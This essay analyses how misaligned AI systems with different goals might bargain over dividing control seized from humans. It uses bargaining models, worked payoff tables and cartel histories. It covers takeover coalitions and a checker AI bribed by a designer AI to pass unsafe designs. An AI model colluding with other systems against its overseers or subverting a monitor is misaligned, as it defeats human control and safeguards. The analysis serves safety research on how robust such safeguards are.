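# Dividing the gains of collusion among AI systems with different goals

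## What there is to divide, and why dividing it is a separate problem

Collusion among AI systems, as AI safety researchers use the term, is unauthorised cooperation between AI systems at the expense of the humans who run them. Much of the concern is about whether such systems could communicate and coordinate without humans noticing. A narrower question is how systems with different goals would divide any control or resources they took from humans together, and whether the one with the smaller share would accept it. The answer matters for the design of safeguards. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), safety schemes that can keep pace with AI progress tend to rely on different systems having different objectives, and collusion immediately undermines them. If disagreements over how to divide the gains reliably prevented such systems from colluding, those schemes would be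 more robust than they appear.

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend and humans would not endorse. The philosopher Simon Goldstein gives the usual account of how this happens in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. Developers do not write goals into a system directly. The system learns them in training, from a reward that may only roughly match what the developers wanted, and a goal that looked right in training may lead to different behavior in new situations. A misaligned AI need not be hostile. The main worry in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is an AI that harms people as a byproduct, for instance by using up resources they need. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, some experts commented that AI has no true goals, while one was willing to call any harmful action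 outside human intention the pursuit of a goal. The looser usage is enough here, as long as each system steers fairly consistently towards some outcomes and two systems steer towards different ones.

Here, a coalition is a group of AI systems that act together against humans while keeping their separate goals. Copies of a single system are an easier case because they would probably share their goals and so have little to divide. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, single out collusion between such copies, but they do not think shared goals are necessary. On their account, it is rational for two AIs to work together at humans' expense if each can achieve its goals more readily by doing so. How much this helps each AI depends on how they divide the gains.

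Nobody has observed AI systems with different goals bargaining over control taken from humans, so the evidence comes mostly from analogies with firms that fix prices, states that negotiate treaties, and allies who fall out over what they have conquered. Experiments with current AI agents add some evidence, at far lower stakes. The analogies are inexact in ways that may matter (AI systems can copy themselves, unlike states), so they are more useful for identifying what could go wrong with a division than for estimating how often it would.

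### A worked example

Suppose neither of two misaligned systems, A and B, could take control from humans on its own, but together they would succeed with probability 0.6. If they fail, they get nothing, perhaps because humans discover the attempt and shut both down. We call whatever they would win the prize, and scale value so that each system puts the whole prize at 1 and getting nothing at 0.

Each system also has a fallback, which is what it expects to get if the two don't agree (bargaining theorists call this the disagreement point). Here the fallback is to stay within human-run arrangements and achieve as much of its goal as those allow, which each system values at 0.2. Finally, we assume that their goals are linear in resources, so twice the resources are worth twice as much.

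A share is the fraction of the prize that goes to one member. If A's share is s, joining the coalition is worth 0.6 × s to A. Staying out is worth 0.2, so A does at least as well by joining when s is at least 1/3. B gets the remaining 1 − s and also needs at least 1/3, so A's share can be at most 2/3. The divisions that give A between 1/3 and 2/3 of the prize make up the bargaining range, the set of divisions that leave every party at least as well off as its fallback.

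| A's share | Expected value to A | Expected value to B | A's gain over fallback | B's gain over fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.15 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| 1/3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1/2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2/3 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The last two columns add up to 0.2 in every row. That 0.2 is the collusive gain, the amount the members can get together beyond the sum of what each would get without the coalition (0.6 minus two fallbacks of 0.2). Its size does not depend on how they divide it. So A and B have a common interest in acting, but they are pure opponents over shares, since whatever one gains the other loses. Some writers think AI systems with different goals are pure opponents on every question, in which case there would be no collusive gain.

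With linear goals, a bargaining range exists whenever the probability of success is at least the sum of the two fallbacks. Suppose each fallback is worth 0.2. At a success probability of 0.4, the only workable division is half each, and neither system gains anything by it. At 0.9, each system needs only 2/9 of the total to match its fallback, so either one's share can be anywhere from 2/9 to 7/9, and the collusive gain rises to 0.5. A takeover that is more likely to succeed is therefore easier to agree on in principle, but it also leaves the systems much more to bargain over.

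Now suppose that A and B expect to fight each other after winning, because they have not agreed on a division or because neither believes the agreement will hold. Each has an even chance in the fight, and the fight destroys half the prize. Joining is then worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15 to each, which is less than their fallback of 0.2, so the coalition does not form. Their goals, their fallbacks and their chance against humans are the same as before. The numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones.

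### Acting together, agreeing on shares, keeping the agreement

A coalition has to manage three things: its members must agree to act together, agree on the shares, and then keep to what they agreed. Writers on AI separated some of this early. In a mailing-list post that compared AI systems to companies, the computer scientist Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, listed bargaining and contract enforcement as distinct costs of cooperating by trade, next to the opportunities that parties miss because one knows things the other does not. (Dai thought two AIs might prefer to merge, which would avoid some of these costs.)

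In the example, agreeing to act together only requires both systems to see that 0.6 is more than 0.4. Goldstein sketches how AI systems might build up to larger forms of cooperation, starting with strikes at companies that employ AI workers, then pooling resources for research that benefits them all, then setting up forces for mutual protection, and finally taxing one another to pay for those forces. Digital currencies and online polls would help them organize this. But every step leaves open how to divide the costs or benefits. The systems would have to decide who pays a tax and at what rate, and research that makes all AI systems more capable will not help them all equally.

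Fearon (1998), in the international relations paper *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, distinguishes wanting to cooperate from agreeing on terms. Fearon objects to the habit of modelling treaties as a Prisoner's Dilemma, the game in which two players each choose to cooperate or to cheat, because it has only one outcome in which both cooperate. Real negotiators nearly always face many possible treaties, and they have to pick one before there is anything to enforce. Fearon defines a bargaining problem as a situation with several self-enforcing agreements that all the parties prefer to no agreement but rank differently. A and B have this problem if the shares between 1/3 and 2/3 would all hold once agreed. Fearon adds that bargaining takes time, because parties hold out in the hope that the other will concede, and that each is usually unsure of the worst terms the other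 would accept.

A and B can both be convinced that they would do better as a coalition and still never form one, because they must agree on a particular division, and A's favourite is B's least favourite. War is the standard example. In the bargaining model that Goldstein applies to AI and humanity, two sides can either divide a pot of resources or fight for the whole of it, and fighting destroys part of the pot. Some peaceful division is therefore better for both than a fight, but wars still happen when the sides disagree about who would win or cannot trust each other to honour the terms.

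Keeping an agreement raises different difficulties from reaching one, and Fearon's model shows how the two conflict. Two parties first bargain over two possible deals. One gives the first party x and the second party 1 − x per unit of time; the other gives them y and 1 − y, with x larger than y. Each party holds out for the deal it prefers until one gives in, and while they wait they lose c₁ and c₂ per unit of time. They then enter a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which either can gain for a while by cheating, but detected cheating ends cooperation for good. The deal is easier to enforce if the parties care more about the future, detect cheating sooner, gain less from it and lose more from a breakdown. Between equally powerful parties, an even deal is also easier to enforce than a lopsided one, because the party with the smaller share is more tempted to cheat.

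Caring about the future has the opposite effect on the bargaining. Suppose both deals would be enforceable and neither party gives in at once. The expected wait until agreement is then

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where r is the rate at which the parties discount the future. A low r means patient parties. Put the two deals at the ends of the range in the example, x = 2/3 and y = 1/3, and set both costs at 0.1. The expected wait is about 3.8 years if r is 10 per cent a year and about 7.7 years if it is 5 per cent. The better deal is worth more to a party that expects to enjoy it for longer, and another year of waiting costs a patient party less.

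A coalition of AI systems that hoped to keep what it won indefinitely would be bargaining over a very long future, which on Fearon's logic gives each member a strong reason to hold out. I would not read the formula as a forecast, because the model allows only two deals, while a prize like this one could be split in any proportion. Fearon suggests that states make few intermediate offers partly because their leaders have to win over ministries and interest groups at home, a constraint that two AI systems might not have. The systems might also have a deadline. If humans could close off the chance to take control next month, members who held out would risk losing it.

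The three tasks are separate, but each affects the others. Fearon points out that parties who expect no deal to hold have no reason to bargain seriously, and A and B are in this position when each expects a fight. How members divide the gains can also determine whether a coalition forms. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) is a theoretical paper on when a group comes to include every player, and it offers advice for designers of negotiating software agents. Agents that divide the surplus they expect over the long run are more likely to reach an efficient outcome than agents that divide only the immediate surplus, but even they may not reach one if any one member can end the agreement alone. The paper therefore favours agreements that end only when all the members consent, which software agents can easily arrange with, for example, collateral in escrow or bonds that a member forfeits on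 leaving. It adds that a coalition that is efficient for its members may be a cartel from everyone else's point of view.

### Two views of how hard the division is

Some participants in the AI safety debate regard the division of gains as a main obstacle to cooperation, for AI systems as much as for people. They argue that people often fail to cooperate because they cannot agree on how to split the gains, as when two children fight over a toy or countries go to war. They can accept that AI systems may become better bargainers than humans, but they ask what would make two AI systems settle on one division when each prefers a different one. A common reply is that the examples are misleading and that enforcement is usually the larger problem. Shirking and infighting persist in big companies because no one can enforce a deal to stop them, and haggling over the terms of such a deal plays little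 part.

The opposing view is that sufficiently capable agents who all gain from a deal will find one. Its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that 20 superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than people) with different goals would naturally end up cooperating with one another and leaving humanity out. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that secretly wants only to make staples and that designs molecular machinery for humans, who have a second AI check the designs. The checker secretly wants only paperclips. The designer can commit itself to share half the universe with any checker that lets the design through, and if the checker can verify the commitment, the humans lose their safeguard. The designer sets the share and the checker only accepts or refuses, so the argument is about how one AI could trust another's promise, not how they would agree on a split.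 Bengio and colleagues likewise expect that faster communication, tools for inspecting one another's workings and better decision theory might let AI systems escape traps like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Inspection might also expose a bluff about a fallback, which would help with the shares. But even if A and B were each certain that the other would accept 1/3, they would still have to decide who gets the rest.

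## How cartels share a market and why the sharing breaks down

A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to limit competition, usually by raising prices. Each member sells less than it would like to at the agreed price, because the price would fall if all of them sold as much as they wanted. The members also have to decide how to share the market, and antitrust cases have produced detailed records of how they do it.

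Harrington, Hüschelrath and colleagues (2015), in *The discontent cartel member and cartel collapse*, used European Commission decisions to work out what cartel members disagree about. Nearly all want prices to rise. They may argue about how far, since firms with higher costs prefer bigger increases, but they argue much more often about who will sell how much. A higher price helps every firm that sells at it, but customers buy only so much at any given price, so an extra ton sold by one member is a ton less for the others. Managers may also value market share beyond the profit it brings, because companies often reward them for sales growth.

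Cartel members sometimes disagree about a price because it would affect their shares differently. Harrington's *How Do Cartels Operate?* (2006), a survey of about 20 cartels, describes one among makers of isostatic graphite, an industrial material. At one meeting, the European members wanted to abolish a special low price for machine shops. The Japanese members, some of whom sold mainly through independent machine shops, objected, and the meeting ended without a decision. All the members wanted high prices, but this increase would have fallen mostly on the Japanese firms' customers.

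### Ways of dividing a market

Almost all the cartels in Harrington's survey had a scheme for sharing sales, and some combined several. They most often based each member's quota, the amount or market share allotted to it, on past sales. Many set quotas at each firm's market share in the one to three years before the collusion began. The vitamin A and E producers used 1988 sales, and the makers of citric acid averaged the previous three years. For folic acid, the Swiss firm Roche negotiated with the Japanese producers as a group, and they settled on 1990 sales, which gave Roche 42 per cent. The Japanese firms then divided the other 58 per cent in proportion to their own 1990 shares.

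Quotas based on past sales rely on a figure that no member had to invent, although each can still lobby for the base year that suits it. To enforce these quotas, members need to know one another's total sales. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990, about 80 per cent of which exchanged information for this purpose. Members of a cartel in pre-insulated pipes had their auditors certify each year's sales and then swapped the certificates. Cartonboard producers sent reports to Fides, a Swiss trust company, which added up the figures and returned the totals.

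Watching sales has an advantage over watching prices, because a firm can keep to the agreed price and still cheat. In the graphite electrode cartel, Showa Denko introduced an electrode 28.75 inches wide and charged the price of a 28-inch one. The other members saw this as a disguised price cut, and Showa Denko dropped the product. A cartel that limits total sales catches such tricks without having to foresee them.

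If each member has its own territory, the others only have to watch for goods crossing a border to detect cheating. In the vitamin B2 market, Roche could check on its Japanese partner Takeda by reading the Japanese government's export statistics, since no other cartel member made the vitamin in Japan. Cartels can also assign each large customer to one supplier, so that a sale by anyone else breaks the agreement. But territories don't stay equal. When exchange rates moved, resellers bought the product where it had become cheap and shipped it to where it was expensive, so one member gained sales and another lost them.

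A joint sales agency, which sells on behalf of all the members, requires the least trust. *Determinants of International Cartel Duration and the Role of Cartel Organization* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) points out that producers who sell through a single distributor cannot deliver to customers themselves, so they cannot cheat, at least in the short run. Such agencies were common when cartels were legal. None of the 81 recent cartels used one, presumably because the authorities can easily spot them.

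Even honest members miss their quotas, because nobody can predict exactly what customers will order. A third of the 81 cartels had agreed beforehand how to correct for this. The simplest way is a side payment, a transfer between members that compensates for an unequal division. Bromine producers once paid each other in cash. Modern cartels prefer buy-backs, in which a firm that has sold too much buys product from one that has sold too little. In the vitamin A cartel, a producer well above its quota at the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the others. A buy-back leaves less evidence than a cash payment, and the firms don't have to agree on how much profit the underseller lost.

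### When one firm has higher costs

Past shares are easy to agree on, but they may not be the most profitable division. Suppose customers will buy 100 tons of a product at any price up to $10 a ton and nothing above that. Firm L can make a ton for $4 and firm H for $7, and either could supply the whole market. If they compete, L charges just under $7, takes every sale and earns about $300, while H earns nothing. These profits are their fallbacks if they can't agree. If they collude, they can charge $10.

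| Tons sold by L | Tons sold by H | L's profit | H's profit | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | $300 | $150 | $450 |
| 75 | 25 | $450 | $75 | $525 |
| 100 | 0 | $600 | $0 | $600 |

The equal split looks fair, but it gives L no more than competition would, so L has no reason to accept it. Each ton that moves from H to L costs H $3 and earns L $6. Joint profit is therefore highest when H makes nothing at all. (If L's costs rose with its output, H would still make a little.)

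H can demand payment for staying idle, because it could push the price back down to $7 by selling again. They could agree on any payment from nothing to $300. If L pays $150, H earns as much as it would from the equal split, and L earns $450 instead of $300. They could disguise the payment as ordinary trade. L would make all 100 tons, sell 70 to customers and sell 30 to H at $5 a ton. H would resell those at $10 a ton and earn its $150.

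Real cartels seem to do this less often than the arithmetic would lead us to expect. Members rarely share information about their costs, so they may not know how much they could gain by moving production. H also has a reason to insist on a quota and keep producing, because if it closes its plant and L later stops paying, H can neither sue nor quickly return to the market. Sometimes firms' costs differ too much for them to agree even on a price. In *What Determines Cartel Success?*, a survey of earlier research, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) cite the American pasta industry of the 1930s, where large firms with low costs and small firms with high costs wanted such different prices that they could not collude even while the law allowed it.

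Cartels can sometimes share their gains without side payments if they have enough separate pieces of business to divide. Dairies in Florida and Texas rigged bids for school milk contracts. The Florida dairies used side payments, while the Texas dairies appear to have divided the contracts among themselves. Both groups came close to monopoly profits.

### Lysine and German cement

In the early 1990s, all five of the world's producers of lysine, an amino acid used in animal feed, belonged to one cartel. According to Harrington and colleagues, they agreed easily on a common price but could not find quotas that satisfied everyone, so they raised the price without any. The increase held for a while, but because they all charged the same price for the same product, nothing determined which of them a customer would choose. Some firms cut their prices to gain share, others cut theirs because they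 had lost share, and the increase collapsed. The producers then negotiated again, and were able to keep the price up once they had agreed on an allocation.

The settlement did not satisfy Sewon, the fourth largest producer, for long. Sewon had a quota of 33,500 tons in 1992, or 13.4 per cent of the market. Its partners gave it 37,000 tons for 1994 and offered 39,000 for 1995. But Sewon was expanding its capacity to 50,000 tons and wanted to sell that much, which it estimated was 20 per cent of the market. By the same estimate, the offer was about 15.6 per cent. The two sides failed to close this gap of less than five percentage points, and Sewon said it would keep cooperating on price but not on quantities. Nobody knows whether the cartel could have survived this, because an FBI investigation, helped by an informant at the member firm Archer Daniels Midland, broke it up in 1995.

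The German cement cartel lasted long enough for a similar dispute to reach its conclusion. From 1991 at the latest, the country's six largest cement makers ran four regional cartels. In the south, they based quotas on average market shares from 1979 to 1989, which gave Heidelberg 40.6 per cent, Schwenk 19.4 and Dyckerhoff 11.3. In the former East Germany, they had no sales history because they had only just bought the old state-owned plants, so they based quotas on those plants' shares of capacity under communism. Members reported their production to the industry's trade association, which let them check that the others were keeping to their quotas.

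Readymix, one of the six, expected reunification to bring a building boom and invested heavily in a plant at Rüdersdorf, near Berlin. The plant's capacity rose from 1.4 million tons a year in 1993 to 2.4 million in 1999, about 40 per cent of Readymix's German capacity. The boom came, but by the late 1990s demand was falling, and Readymix was left with a large modern plant and a quota that reflected the past. It also owned concrete companies, which bought some of their cement from other cartel members. In November 2001 it announced that it would supply these companies itself, and in February 2002 it began doing so, which in effect raised its quota at its partners' expense. The cartel ended that month, and one member went to the German competition authority to ask for amnesty. HeidelbergCement later tried to buy Readymix, but the authority blocked the purchase.

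Harrington and colleagues model why a firm might join a cartel and then wreck it. In one of their numerical examples, four firms share the market equally, so each sells a quarter of total demand, which we set at 1 per period. Profit in the next period is worth 0.7 of profit now. If we count profit in units of the margin per sale, a firm that keeps to its quota forever earns 0.25 / (1 − 0.7), or about 0.83. A firm that undercuts the others sells its full capacity once, after which the cartel collapses and nobody earns anything. It therefore does better to keep to its quota if its capacity is 0.6, but to cheat if its capacity is 0.9 and demand does not grow. Growth of 25 per cent would raise the value of its quota to about 1.04, so a firm with a large plant may join in the hope of growth and cheat when none comes.

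The model treats quotas as fixed, but a small change in them could be enough to settle the dispute. A share of 27 per cent would be worth 0.9 to the large firm and would keep it in the cartel, while taking less than one percentage point from each of the other three. But in the model the other firms cannot see its capacity. If they gave 27 per cent to any firm that claimed to have a large plant, a firm with a small one would make the same claim. So they keep the equal split and accept the risk, provided they think there is at least a 71 per cent chance that their partner is content. Harrington and colleagues offer the model to show that this behaviour can be rational, not to estimate how often it happens.

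### How long cartels last and what ends them

Disputes over shares are not enough to defeat collusion. In their survey, Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels last about five years on average, though many collapse within a year and others last for decades. Their case studies cover 19 industries and 50 separate periods of collusion, with a median length of six years and a mean of 14. The De Beers diamond cartel ran for a century before it first broke down. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little success, formed a cartel in 1894 that lasted about eight years, and in 1906 formed another that lasted 50. Levenstein and Suslow compare cartels with new American firms, more than 60 per cent of which leave their industry within five years.

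Outsiders who entered the market ended just over a third of the 50 periods of collusion. Bargaining problems ended about a quarter, war 15 per cent and legal action a little over 10 per cent. Secret cheating, which economists had long considered the main threat, ended only three periods. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that the biggest challenges for a cartel are entry and the need to adjust its agreement when conditions change.

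A newcomer can reopen the question of shares, because existing members who invite it to join the cartel have to give up some of their sales. When a cartel invited a newcomer and its members could not agree on new quotas, Levenstein and Suslow attributed the breakdown to bargaining, not entry. They also trace many price wars to bargaining. Historians of the bromine and tea cartels found price wars that began because members disagreed about the terms of their agreement. In an older theory, a price war is instead a punishment that firms start when they cannot tell whether a partner has cheated or demand has fallen.

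The later study of 81 cartels gives a different picture, partly because the authorities had become much more active.

| What ended the cartel | Number of cartels | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation that followed from another case | 13 | 8.8 |
| Complaint by a customer | 7 | 4.0 |
| Other action by the authorities, including cases with whistleblowers | 29 | 8.2 |
| A member's application for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 |
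| Growth of outside producers | 7 | 6.4 |
| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 |

These cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven. No row in the table records a failure to agree on shares, but such a failure probably led to some of the amnesty applications. One member of a laminated-tube cartel reported the others because it wanted to enter the American market, which the agreement had closed to it. Shell reported a wax cartel a month after its members met and failed to agree on prices.

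Levenstein and Suslow also estimated which practices go with longer-lasting cartels. They looked at what they call natural death, which excludes cases where the authorities ended a cartel without help from a member. Cartels with a compensation scheme, such as buy-backs, faced about a seventh of the risk of natural death that other cartels did. Those that punished cheats faced about four times the risk, apparently because punishment was often a sign of disagreement about the terms. When the pipe maker Løgstør rejected the terms that the industry leader ABB proposed, prices in major markets fell by 20 per cent, though the producers went on meeting. Dividing territories or customers made no clear difference to the risk of natural death, but it went with a lower risk that the authorities would break up the cartel.

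The estimates are based on only 32 breakups and may overstate the benefit of compensation. Levenstein and Suslow counted a cartel as having a compensation scheme if it used one at any time, and longer-lasting cartels had more time to adopt one. This can't explain the result for punishment, since those cartels also had more time to punish.

The claim that disputes over quotas destroy cartels is therefore partly right. Bargaining problems affected virtually every cartel in the 19 industries but ended only about a quarter of them. Many cartels fought over shares, reached a new settlement and carried on. The true proportion could be higher, because firms that never got past the first meeting leave few records, or lower, because the authorities may never have discovered the cartels that worked best. Broader samples don't settle the matter, because they tend to combine cheating and disagreement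 in one category, which accounts for between 24 and 59 per cent of breakdowns.

### From firms to AI systems

Members of a cartel cannot sue a partner for cheating, and neither could AI systems that conspired against humans. Cartels have coped with this surprisingly well. Before the Second World War, firms in many countries signed cartel agreements that were legal but unenforceable in court. American sugar refiners had their trade association hear accusations of cheating, and an accused firm could try to prove its innocence there. Still, many cartels relied on honest outsiders, such as auditors, trust companies and government statisticians, to check the facts. A coalition of AI systems might have no comparable outsiders, especially after taking over the institutions that produce the relevant records, but it might not need them if the systems could inspect one another directly.

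The Readymix problem probably applies to AI systems too, and more severely. A cement plant takes years to build, but an AI system might gain computing power or improve itself much faster, and it would soon consider a share based on its earlier strength too small. Developers also keep training new systems, so a coalition that took a long time to prepare would have to offer each capable newcomer a share or risk having it as an opponent.

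AI systems could not use past sales to divide something that none of them had ever owned. The cement makers had no past sales in East Germany either, and used another figure instead. AI systems might settle on the computing power each already controlled, or on an equal split. Each would presumably favour whichever rule gave it the most, as firms do when choosing base years.

Firms also have money as a common unit. In the two-firm example, H doesn't care whether its $150 comes from making goods or from L's payment. AI systems with different goals might have no equivalent of money, at least after a takeover, which would make it harder to compensate a member that gave something up. They could still trade things that one valued more than the other did, much as the Texas dairies divided up contracts.

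Cartel members can also try again after a failure. The lysine producers lost some profit when their first attempt failed, then agreed on quotas. AI systems could negotiate repeatedly before they acted, as long as humans did not notice. But if they quarrelled during an attempt to take control, humans might shut them all down, leaving them unable to learn from the failure as the Swedish brewers did. After taking control, they would have plenty of time to renegotiate, provided that each of them survived.

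Firms seldom have to worry about survival in that sense. Cartels sometimes try to drive outsiders from the market, but a member that falls out with its partners can usually go back to competing with them. Sewon could still sell lysine, and the Mexican company Cemex eventually bought Readymix. A firm with 60 per cent of a market also can't easily use it to seize the rest. An AI system with 60 per cent of the world's resources might be able to, so its partner would have to treat its own share partly as a means of defence.

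## Whether AI systems with different goals have anything to share

All the firms in a cartel want money, so they all benefit from a higher price. AI systems with unrelated goals might have no such common interest, and some people hope that humans could exploit this. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* describes this hope, although its title suggests that it argues the opposite. The reasoning is that systems misaligned with humans are probably misaligned with each other too, so humans might set things up so that each does better by betraying the others. A stronger version is that such systems are pure opponents and can gain nothing from each other in the long run.

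### The dispute over constant-sum goals

Almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more resources. Two systems that want to fill the universe with different things will therefore both want all of it, and neither can use what the other takes. Some AI safety writers conclude that the two are in a constant-sum contest, which they usually call zero-sum, where one side's gain always equals the other's loss. On this view, the systems might ally out of necessity, but the alliance would end once one could overpower the other.

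People who, like Yudkowsky, expect that superintelligences would cooperate reply that this leaves out an outcome. Suppose A and B each care only about getting the universe for themselves.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gets everything | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B gets everything | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither does, because humans defeat both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a constant-sum contest, A's and B's values would add up to the same total in every row, and here they don't. Rescaling the values can't make the totals equal. If it could, B's value would be a − b × (A's value) in every row, for some constants a and b with b positive. The first row requires a = b and the second requires a = 1, so B's value would have to be 1 minus A's. In the third row, that formula gives B a value of 1, but B's actual value is 0.

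So both systems prefer a coin flip for everything, worth 0.5 to each, to joint defeat, which is worth 0. Even a 1 per cent chance of winning would be better than joint defeat. This is because their goals are different but not opposed. A system whose only goal is to make staples has no reason to care whether a universe without staples contains paperclips or people. If the two systems' goals were exact opposites, A would value its own win at 1, B's win at −1 and joint defeat at 0, so the coin flip would be worth 0 on average, the same as joint defeat.

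The two sides disagree about the third row. Those who call the contest zero-sum have in mind systems so much more capable than humans that people could no longer stop them, and they expect any war between the systems to end with one winner. That leaves only the first two rows, which are constant-sum. This side also treats humans as another contestant, as likely as B to ally with A. The other side assumes that humans can still shut both systems down, which gives the systems a reason to work together.

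The second assumption is the one that matters for a coalition against humans, since a system that could not lose to humans would not need a partner. Counting humans as a third contestant doesn't rule out an alliance either. Suppose exactly one of the three will get everything, and each has a one in three chance. The contest is constant-sum, because the values add up to 1 in every outcome, but A and B could still have a reason to ally against humans. If they could be sure of beating humans together, and then flipped a coin to decide which of them gets everything, each would have a one in two chance.

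The zero-sum view is more plausible as an account of what happens after humans have lost. If each of the winning AI systems wants everything, and fighting would destroy little, they have little left to gain from each other. Supporters of this view think a war on Earth would use up a trivial amount compared with the resources of a galaxy. The prospect of such a war affects whether the AI systems would keep their bargain, but it doesn't remove their reason to make one.

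The coin-flip argument is also limited because it compares joining an alliance only with certain defeat, and a system may get something it values by leaving humans in charge. In the example from the first section, the alliance has a 0.6 chance of success, so joining for a coin flip is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to each system, more than the 0.2 it gets if humans stay in charge. If the chance of success were 0.3, joining would be worth only 0.15, and both systems would prefer to leave humans in charge even though neither goal is opposed to the other.

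A gain from collusion doesn't guarantee that collusion happens. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* calls arguments that advanced systems will inevitably collude "ill-founded", because collusion tends to get harder as the systems' knowledge and roles become more diverse and adversarial. That objection is compatible with the payoff table. For example, auditors and the firms they audit could often both profit from fraud, but much of the time they don't commit it.

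### How the form of a goal changes the room for a deal

How much two systems can gain from an agreement depends on how much each values extra resources as it acquires more. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* distinguishes linear goals, like those in the example, from goals with diminishing or increasing returns. A system with diminishing returns values each extra unit of resources less than the last, so it dislikes risk, while one with increasing returns values each unit more and likes risk.

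The table compares two ways of sharing the prize in the example, an even split and a coin flip for all of it. Both systems have the same kind of goal, and the values account for the 0.4 chance that the takeover fails.

| Value of a share s to its owner | Joining for an even split | Joining for a coin flip | Staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| √s (diminishing returns) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| s (linear) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
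| s² (increasing returns) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Linear systems are indifferent to which method they use. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, gives the example of a paperclip maximiser with twice the power of a staple maximiser. If neither system's product helps the other's goal, both are indifferent between a guaranteed split of two thirds to one third and a fight for everything with those same chances of winning. Dividing peacefully then gains them only what the fight would have destroyed. Such systems can still have a lot to gain from acting together against humans, as A and B do.

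Diminishing returns create a further gain from splitting the prize instead of flipping a coin for all of it. Suppose A values its share s at √s, and B values the rest at 1 − s. The coin flip is worth 1/2 on average to each. A guaranteed quarter of the prize is also worth √(1/4) = 1/2 to A, and it leaves B with 3/4. If A gets 36 per cent instead, both do better than with the coin flip, with 0.60 for A and 0.64 for B. Any share for A between a quarter and a half leaves both at least as well off as with the coin flip.

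Only one of the two systems has to dislike risk for this to work. Tomasik compares it to insurance, where the company hardly cares about the risk of a single loss but its customer does, so both can gain from a policy. In an extreme case, a system that wanted little beyond one permanent copy of itself could give up nearly all of its claim on the universe in return for certainty of getting that copy.

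A system like that takes little to satisfy after a takeover, but it may also be reluctant to attempt one. Suppose staying within human-run arrangements gives each system the use of resources equal to a fifth of the prize. This is worth 0.2 to a linear system, as before, and √0.2, or about 0.45, to one with the square-root goal. For the second system, joining makes sense only if 0.6 × √s is at least 0.45. It would need 5/9 of the prize, while a linear partner would need 1/3. They could still agree to give the square-root system between 5/9 and 2/3, but that range is a third as wide as the one between two linear systems. If both had the square-root goal, each would need 5/9, so no division could satisfy them, and a lottery over the prize would make the gamble worse.

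So it matters what kind of goals misaligned systems would have, and nobody knows. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* finds it quite plausible that unintended goals will take few resources to satisfy. Its leading candidates are systems that seek reward without caring much about wider influence. Such a system might have little use for a galaxy. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* gives a more general reason to expect diminishing returns, which is that an agent does the most valuable things first and then runs out of them. But it also suggests that developers might need to reward later, smaller improvements more heavily to keep a system learning, which could produce increasing returns. It doesn't settle which to expect.

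A goal can also have several parts. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay about how people with different moral views might share the future, points out that very rich people may turn to whichever of their preferences take the most resources to satisfy. Once their ordinary wants are met, the preferences that remain could be close to linear. The same could happen to an AI system, which might readily agree to cooperate today in return for a little computing power and still bargain like a linear maximiser over a galaxy.

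An even split works poorly for agents with increasing returns. Tomasik imagines an agent for whom the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. Half the matter in the universe would give this agent a quarter of the maximum value, while a coin flip for all of it would give it half on average. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. Two of them could make a deal by lottery. One reader of *All About Concave and Convex Agents* suggested a coin weighted by their relative power, with the loser handing over everything. Other readers pointed out that an agent that keeps making such bets will almost certainly lose everything eventually, so powerful agents of this kind should be uncommon.

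In extreme cases, a lottery may not satisfy the winner for long. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* describes a fictional agent whose utility doubles with each extra unit of resources. It has conquered everything except one house, whose owner has a bomb that could destroy the universe. The agent attacks with a one in eighty billion chance of success, because even that tiny gain in resources would multiply its utility enormously. A partner could never safely keep a small territory next to such an agent.

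### Wanting different things

Even two linear systems can gain from trade if they value different parts of the prize. Tomasik's paperclip maximiser values planets for their iron and carbon, which it can make into steel, while a rival that runs simulations of happy minds values stars for their energy. Suppose the maximiser places 90 per cent of the total value on the planets and 10 per cent on the stars, and its rival does the reverse. Each gets 50 per cent of the value if they split both evenly, but 90 per cent if the maximiser takes the planets and its rival takes the stars.

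This makes the coalition much easier to form. If the takeover has a 0.6 probability of success, joining is now worth 0.54 to each member, compared with 0.30 under an even split. The takeover would be worth attempting at any success probability above about 0.22, compared with 0.4 if the members wanted the same things. Forethought lists other differences that people could trade on, such as whether they prefer resources nearby or far away, whether they prefer them now or later, and how they feel about risks that nobody can remove.

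Two parties can sometimes use the same resources to serve both their goals. Forethought calls the result a hybrid good. In its example, a group that values bliss and a group that values wisdom build a society of blissful, wise beings. Tomasik's example is a staple with room for a paperclip inside. But Forethought doubts that hybrid goods would help much when both goals are linear and each has a very particular best use for resources, since any compromise would probably be far from the best use for either.

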